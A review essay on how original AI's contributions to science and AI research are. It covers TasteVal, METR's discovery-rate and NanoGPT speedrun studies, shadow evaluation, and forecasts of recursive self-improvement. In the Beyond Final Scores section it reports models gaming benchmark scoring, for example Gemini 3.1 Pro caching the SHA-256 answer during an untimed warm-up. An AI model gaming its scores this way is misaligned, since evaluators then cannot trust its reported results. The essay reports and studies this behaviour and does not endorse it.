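Laboratory discoveries raise the same question about earlier papers. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. After years of work, they found out how one family of these elements reached so many bacterial species. The elements make their own shells and attach them to tails from many viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Before publishing, the team asked Google's AI co-scientist how the elements had spread so widely. Within two days, the system had ranked the same explanation first among five hypotheses.

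The experiments had already confirmed the answer, but the paper was not yet public, so the system could not have copied the conclusion. However, New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had received the team's 2023 paper, whose title says these elements steal viral tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found it could also use tails floating outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

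The remaining step was therefore short, though it had taken the researchers years. The system may have succeeded because it ignored a restriction that the researchers took for granted. This could be a real advantage of AI, or it could be luck, since a system that overlooks restrictions will often propose impossible things. One successful hypothesis isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The question was also very well framed, by people who already knew it had an answer.

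### Has the rate of discovery risen?

Individual cases can't show how much AI has added to research as a whole. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. It used AI agents to collect records for many problems and checked whether progress had sped up since about January 2026.

The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit.

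| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Counted until | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 |

Finding a flaw is a discovery, but it seldom requires a new idea. The rise in reported vulnerabilities may also reflect how much companies now spend on looking for them. Vulnerabilities that attackers used increased by only 10% over the previous six months in one database, compared with 45% for all reported vulnerabilities.

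In mathematics, METR thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so nobody could pick the problems after seeing the solutions. AI had helped settle three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. Solutions to Erdős problems also became more frequent, but METR dated many of them by the year of the paper cited, a method the database's editor had warned against.

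Optimization records showed no clear change. METR followed seven of them, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the amount of computation grows with the size of the matrices. AI had set some records in training speed, but progress was no faster than before. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result for all five problems they tried. People may have spent less on these problems than on finding vulnerabilities, or the problems may suit AI less well. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, in which case the public records would not include them.

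Two of these findings are already out of date. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the matrix exponent by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.3713. In October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large, using an approach that Aaronson calls completely different from earlier ones. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the exact value, so this record can never improve. These results concern extremely large matrices and don't mean that existing software runs faster. METR's other six records measure practical performance.

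The acceleration is also visible in the lists of famous problems, without counting preprints. In August, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI has since settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long.

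### The missing failures

Companies announce the problems their systems solve but rarely list the ones they fail to solve. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) was surprised that OpenAI's 372 results did not include the conjecture and wrote, "Surely they tried it". If they did, OpenAI has not published the failure. It is also not known how many other problems Physical Superintelligence tried before or alongside the conjecture.

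One new idea is enough to show that an AI system can have new ideas, even if many failed attempts went unreported. The new inequality in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is a good candidate. But calculating a success rate requires knowing the number of attempts. The DeepMind study is valuable because it reports both successes and attempts. Of the 700 problems it covered, 13 got correct and meaningful answers, and only five of those answers seemed new, a rate of 0.7%. Current systems would surely do better, but we can't tell by how much from a list of their successes.

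The choice of problems is selective too. Mathematicians can state a conjecture precisely, and a computer can check any proposed proof, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts at little risk. In most sciences each attempt needs an experiment, and the hardest part is often deciding what to ask. A company could at least avoid selective reporting by publishing its list of problems before a run begins and then reporting the result for each.

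## How original is AI's work on AI research itself?

Most AI research depends on experiments, which use expensive computing time. Choosing the right ones is part of what researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures only the last two, because it sets the problem in advance. TasteVal measures what the chosen experiments achieve, whereas Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares models' choices with experts' preferences.

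### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published one they decided not to use. In that task, the participant gets about 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts new text, and every language counts equally. The raw text includes about 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment would give each language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. Later experiments could test whether filtering or a different mixture works better.

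The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the Coder, programs it, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. It rejects descriptions that leave out important decisions, and it is not allowed to suggest what to try next. Differences in scores should therefore come mainly from the choice of experiments. The Researcher can use one H100, a processor for AI work, for 40 hours. Experiments run one at a time.

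Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before they began. They had the same budget and Coder as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach the same score

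An expert's attempt and a model's rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time each took to reach the weaker one's final score. Scores run from 0 for a deliberately weak solution to 1 for the expert's final result, and can go higher. If the expert takes the full 40 hours to reach 1, and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5, the compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model ends with 0.5 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.5 after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only the final scores, so it would be 1.5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

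### Faster, but how much better?

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
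| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), up from every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

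These two rates can differ so much because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to everyone's score, so that the expert has 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1 in 20 hours, which gives it a compute multiplier of 2 and a performance multiplier of 1.1. A newer model that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1 in 10 hours. Its compute multiplier doubles to 4, but its performance multiplier rises only 9%, to 1.2. The 3-month doubling therefore shows that models reach good results much sooner than before, while the results themselves are improving far more slowly.

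The comparison favors the human experts in some ways. It sets the models' typical attempts against the best of about three human attempts, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have hurt the models' results, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code (0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were separate).

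In other ways the tasks favor the models, because each comes with a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom has. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out how to measure their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the experts it was compared with had the official scores. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

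The experts were also better at deciding which results to trust. The strongest began by measuring how much the results of identical experiments varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check it. More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, it often predicted results and decided what would make it stop an experiment early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though this gain could be due to chance.

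### Did the models invent anything?

A model could get all these results without a single new idea. To find out how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted submissions into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed submissions combine known components in a way that no earlier work does, but use each one essentially as published.
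- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one known component.
- Invented submissions have at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

Claude Fable 5.0, which could search the web for earlier work, labelled 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and classed none as invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments, some of which failed, from the most efficient attempts. Most submissions from attempts with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better attempts were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30.

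The experts did not invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. There were only about two dozen submissions, so even if experts invented something one time in ten, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no inventions at all. The study therefore can't show whether people are more inventive than models on these tasks.

The tasks also give participants little reason to invent new methods. Someone who spends 20 hours on an untested idea loses half the time budget if it fails, while tuning and combining known methods usually brings some improvement. A system capable of invention might therefore reasonably not attempt it on these tasks.

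The labels also depend on a language model's judgement. A model that searches hard enough can find some precedent for almost any component, just as GPT-5.4 read papers on each part of a combination that reviewers had praised and then dismissed it. A test could give the labeller methods that researchers agree were inventions and let it search only literature published before them. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report such a test, so we don't know how often their labeller would recognize a real invention.

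*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a different definition of novelty and found a few novel solutions. Seven models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.7, worked on 36 tasks that included training models, speeding up software and solving puzzles. The researchers took the best of each model's three attempts at each task, 252 solutions in all, and had Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. They then checked by hand every solution that Opus 4.8 had labeled novel.

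The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions (1.2%) were novel. In one of these, Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the parts accordingly and corrected the remaining errors. These techniques already existed, and the novelty lay in seeing that they suited the task. TasteVal's labeller might have called this solution composed or modified, so the two studies do not necessarily disagree.

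The manual check could remove solutions that Opus 4.8 had wrongly labeled novel, but it could not recover novel solutions that the model had missed. Choosing the best-scoring attempts also left out new ideas that did not work well. The true share of novel attempts could be higher than 1.2%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited loopholes in the scoring. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that produces a digital fingerprint of a file. It stored the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Such a trick has no value as research, though it may be unusual. Jaffe and Sherburn discarded such submissions and found none among the newest models' final submissions.

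### The NanoGPT records

People have worked on the NanoGPT speedrun long enough to invent things, so we know more about what invention looks like there. Contributors to this public competition try to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

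METR, with help from Claude Code, classified each record by the depth of its idea.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Simple use of existing software, or new settings | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the amount of data per training step in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of one from another area | Giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
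| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

Muon is a method for adjusting a model's internal values during training. It began in the speedrun, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

METR also recorded where each idea came from. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contributors were mostly catching up with published research. A third of the later records were inventions. TasteVal's tasks are new, so its participants, like the early speedrun contributors, can make a lot of progress with known methods. The lack of inventions is therefore not surprising.

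Inventions contributed the least to the speedrun. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations 3.0 times, and inventions 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speedup. But these figures cover only the time saved in the competition, and most of Muon's value may lie in its use elsewhere.

Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. This is weak evidence that AI ideas are less original, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time. One of the systems, Station, made a useful discovery that required no new method. It found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had overlooked for months.

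### How far does an agent's budget go?

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare AI agents with people who had the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would. On smaller budgets the agent achieves more than people would, and on larger ones it achieves less.

METR estimated, mainly from interviews with two leading contributors, that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 had an expenditure horizon of about $2,300. Opus 4.8 had one of about $3,300, the point at which it had improved the training time by about 1.3%, as people would have for the same money. With the full $10,000, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, compared with an expected gain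 of about 4% for people.

These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR could estimate only roughly. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The agents spent most of their money on experiments. METR thinks a better set-up would have made them cheaper to run, but probably wouldn't have raised the largest improvement they could find by much.

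The project's maintainer reviewed the changes made by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and considered about 70% of them good enough to include. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of the program's data loading, which the model devised after studying how long each training step took. The maintainer rejected another GPT-5.5 change that stopped updating part of the network once the result was within about 0.001 of the target, because it was too closely fitted to that target. Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings, with little novelty. The maintainer thought these would be less useful for other models than human contributions, which more often change the model's design.

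On TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts. Jaffe and Sherburn could not calculate an expenditure horizon for Opus 5.5 on the four tasks they examined, because the model outperformed the experts at lower cost throughout. The most likely reason for the difference is that people had already spent nearly two years improving the NanoGPT program, so few easy gains remained. Agents seem to do best where known methods can still produce large gains.

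### Research without a score

All these tasks give the agent a number to improve, but many research questions have no such number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such questions with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a paper that was not yet public, then had researchers who wrote the paper review the agent's work. The agent could not have seen the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

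The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on how to detect when data in tables differs from the data a model usually receives. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate funds for experiments.

| Criterion | Personas | Data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
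| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Both reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers, yet neither gave any other criterion a higher score than originality. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why this wasn't enough:

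- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then treated the failures as firm negative results.
- They did not respond creatively to problems. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. One agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the more than 100 hours that remained.
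- They used their time and money badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one settled on a method after 5 hours although it had planned to explore for 42.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, for example.

The agents could therefore come up with a first idea, but had trouble finding a better one when it failed. A benchmark that scores only initial proposals would miss this weakness. TasteVal gives some evidence that models are getting better at persisting, at least when they have a score to guide them. 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved after 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

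Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The instructions required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The researchers repeated one of the evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though this model spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

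The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors worked for months, and nobody gave other researchers the same question and six days. Many capable people might also have failed to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS in that time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that lack of time was not the main problem, since the agents stopped exploring early. But a human comparison would show whether these failures are specific to AI or common in rushed research.

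### Choosing the next step

Much of research consists of smaller decisions about what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on sessions in which the company's researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the proposal from Opus 4.5 better in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview, a newer model, better in 64%.

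These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because every case was one in which the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic says the same, and uses the test mainly to compare models. It also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's choice had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, and p is the share of all decisions that are detours, the model would win more than half the time only if

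0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5

This requires p to be above 0.68, so more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours.

The 20% figure shows that the judge doesn't automatically favour proposals from other Claude models. But the judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, while nobody had tried the model's alternative. A plausible suggestion can easily look better than a choice that went wrong. Carrying out both the researcher's step and the model's for a random sample of decisions would test judgement more fairly. It still wouldn't test originality, because the best next step is often routine, such as repeating an experiment to check the result.

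## What do these measurements imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

The quality of AI's ideas matters to forecasts because better ideas produce more progress from the same amount of computing power. A company can run thousands of copies of a model as researchers, but most of their ideas need to be tested in experiments, and the processors to run those experiments are scarce. A researcher who needs half as much computing power to reach the same result effectively has twice as many processors.

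Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the pace through labour alone would take nine times as much labour. The formula has no term for research taste, but TasteVal's compute multiplier acts like extra computing, so doubling the multiplier would raise the pace by about 41%. Taste would matter even more once AI labour is plentiful and computing is the main limit.

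### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, forecasts when AI will automate AI research and when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will follow. The time between the two depends heavily on how fast research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Better taste speeds up research, which produces models with better taste. If this feedback alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before, the forecasters call the result a taste-only singularity. For example, if the first doubling took a year and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop real progress before then.

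Forecasters used to rely on judgement to set the rate at which research taste improves. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 imply that taste doubles with about every 8-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put the 4.6-point figure into the AI Futures Model and ran 10,000 simulations.

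| Forecast | Taste doubles every 8 points | Taste doubles every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, because they depend on several assumptions:

- The rate since December 2025 continues. Before then, each doubling took 15.7 points.
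- Taste improves as fast in leading companies' research, which runs many large experiments at once, as it does on TasteVal's single processor.
- Kokotajlo's other estimates are right.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, above all choosing problems, improve as fast as designing experiments and interpreting the results.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose that choosing problems and running experiments well contribute equally to taste. If models improved at running experiments at the measured rate but didn't improve at choosing problems, taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed. If they also improved at choosing problems, but half as fast, taste would double every 6.1 points.

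Even the measured rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so TasteVal doesn't rule out the original 8.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and this skill has improved more steadily. The models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score will equal the previous one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. A single smooth curve fits these results fairly well, with no obvious jump in December 2025. The two measures use different scales, but their different patterns are some reason to doubt that every part of taste improves at the same rate.

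### The apple-picking model

A single number for taste can't separate finding easy improvements faster from finding deeper ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats them separately. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people pick slowly but can reach the whole tree.

share of apples left = λe^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

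Here, λ is the share of apples the robot can reach, and h and a are how much people and agents have searched. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the possible improvements to a program, $100,000 of human work makes h equal to 1, and agents do ten times as much searching for the same money. On a budget of $50,000, agents alone would leave 40% of the improvements unfound and people alone would leave 61%. On $200,000, agents would still leave 40%, but people would leave only 14%. Both would leave the same share at about $92,000. This crossing point is the expenditure horizon, which METR estimated for agents on the NanoGPT speedrun.

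In this model, each new generation of agents produces a burst of progress, and then research returns to the pace people can manage. Running a second copy of the same agent adds little because it can find only the same ideas. Most other models of automated research assume that AI gives researchers a lasting increase in speed or acts as extra researchers.

Cunningham and Shetty's examples fit the metaphor. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by 11%, but they were mostly small adjustments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, while the Muon optimizer, invented by people, saved 21%. These results date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer agents can probably do better. Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of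 the agents' reach is also imprecise, since they put it in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

TasteVal found large gains in speed but no inventions. This would make sense if newer models were mostly finding the easy improvements faster, but diminishing returns on each task could also explain why final scores have risen more slowly.

Progress can still be self-sustaining in the apple-picking model if each generation of agents makes a bigger improvement to the next than the previous generation did. That depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured.

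### The economics of self-improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, the number of index points gained when algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient. Each extra index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 0.154. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

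The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. This gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09 per point

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but an average over 16 index points hides any recent rise. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally put the speed-up at about 12 times. If going from 4 to 12 took fewer than about seven index points, the recent gain would be above the threshold. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and speeding up tasks raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because experiments still need computing power.

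Some of the other evidence Cunningham and colleagues list is weaker than it looks, including the Stanford study's ratings of untested ideas and Anthropic's comparison of next steps in cases where a researcher had taken a detour.

### Adding taste to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experimental computing ln 2/4.6, or 0.151, more effective. Their condition for self-sustaining progress then amounts to

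γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) > 0.154

The quantity γ is how much one index point adds to the work a given amount of AI labour can do, excluding gains from better taste. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The table shows the γ needed if a company splits its research spending equally, either between AI researchers and experiments or among AI researchers, experiments and human researchers. The rows for 3.1 and 8.8 points use the ends of TasteVal's 95% interval.

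| Improvement in taste | No human researchers | A third of spending on people |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.1 points | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Doubles every 4.6 points | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Doubles every 8.8 points | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.31 | 0.46 |

If there are no human researchers, adding taste at the measured rate lowers the required γ from just above the estimated range to near the bottom of it. If people still account for a third of spending, the required γ stays just outside that range. Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress in this second case could sustain itself only if γ is in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

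The second case is closer to the present. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, and that experiments made up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. AI that directs experiments very well but leaves people to do much of the other work might therefore not be enough. The calculation also assumes that γ doesn't already include some of the benefit of taste. If it does, the true requirement is higher.

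### Has the acceleration begun?

The most discussed evidence for acceleration is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

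The faster fall shows that OpenAI's training improved, but not whether people or AI systems had the ideas. The pseudonymous writer gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. This explanation fits the small difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The same article mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

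Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

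METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the claim about AI's role.

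Reasoning models are another possible cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning a year later.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will match or surpass human experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.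 His median date for full automation was 2040.

Rapid progress in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, which depends on costly experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil, among others, for the view that scarce computing could slow automated AI research. Some methods also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. An agent limited to small experiments might discard such a method. Davidson still expects this to slow acceleration only slightly, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

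### Does acceleration need radically new ideas?

AI can speed up research a great deal while people supply the ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. That share may understate the agents' influence, since a good idea takes few words. If choosing what to work on took a tenth of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, researchers could work ten times as fast even if AI contributed no original ideas.

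Known ideas can also produce large gains, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. But its contributors could borrow from thousands of researchers outside the competition. The field of AI as a whole has fewer outside sources to borrow from, so once it has used up the known methods, more of its progress will have to come from new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such an acceleration could stall. Suppose training has two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing used by that process, training would become only twice as efficient. Further progress would require ideas for the other process. Original ideas may therefore matter less for starting an acceleration than for keeping it going. But an ordinary-looking search could find a method that makes AI better at having deeper ideas, so a stall might be brief.

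### Do safety frameworks test for original ideas?

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that AI could reach without producing original ideas. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when its capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra estimates, very roughly, that doubling the overall pace of progress now requires AI to make researchers about ten times as productive. That gain could come entirely from faster coding and analysis.

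This is a sensible threshold for safety, because rapid progress leaves less time for precautions whether the ideas came from people or AI. But it relies on acceleration that has already happened or that the company expects. A test of originality might indicate earlier whether acceleration is likely to last.

Jaffe and Sherburn note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. However, Chan and colleagues find that existing benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering rather than on generating and prioritizing research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite results from developers' own reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but these results mostly concern optimization and debugging.

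Chan and colleagues suggest that companies also track how researchers spend their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, which could show indirectly whether people are letting AI choose which problems to work on. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a more direct measure, the share of technical advances that AI produces. If companies also graded the depth of each advance, as METR did for the NanoGPT records, they could tell whether AI was supplying new ideas or only finding easy improvements faster.
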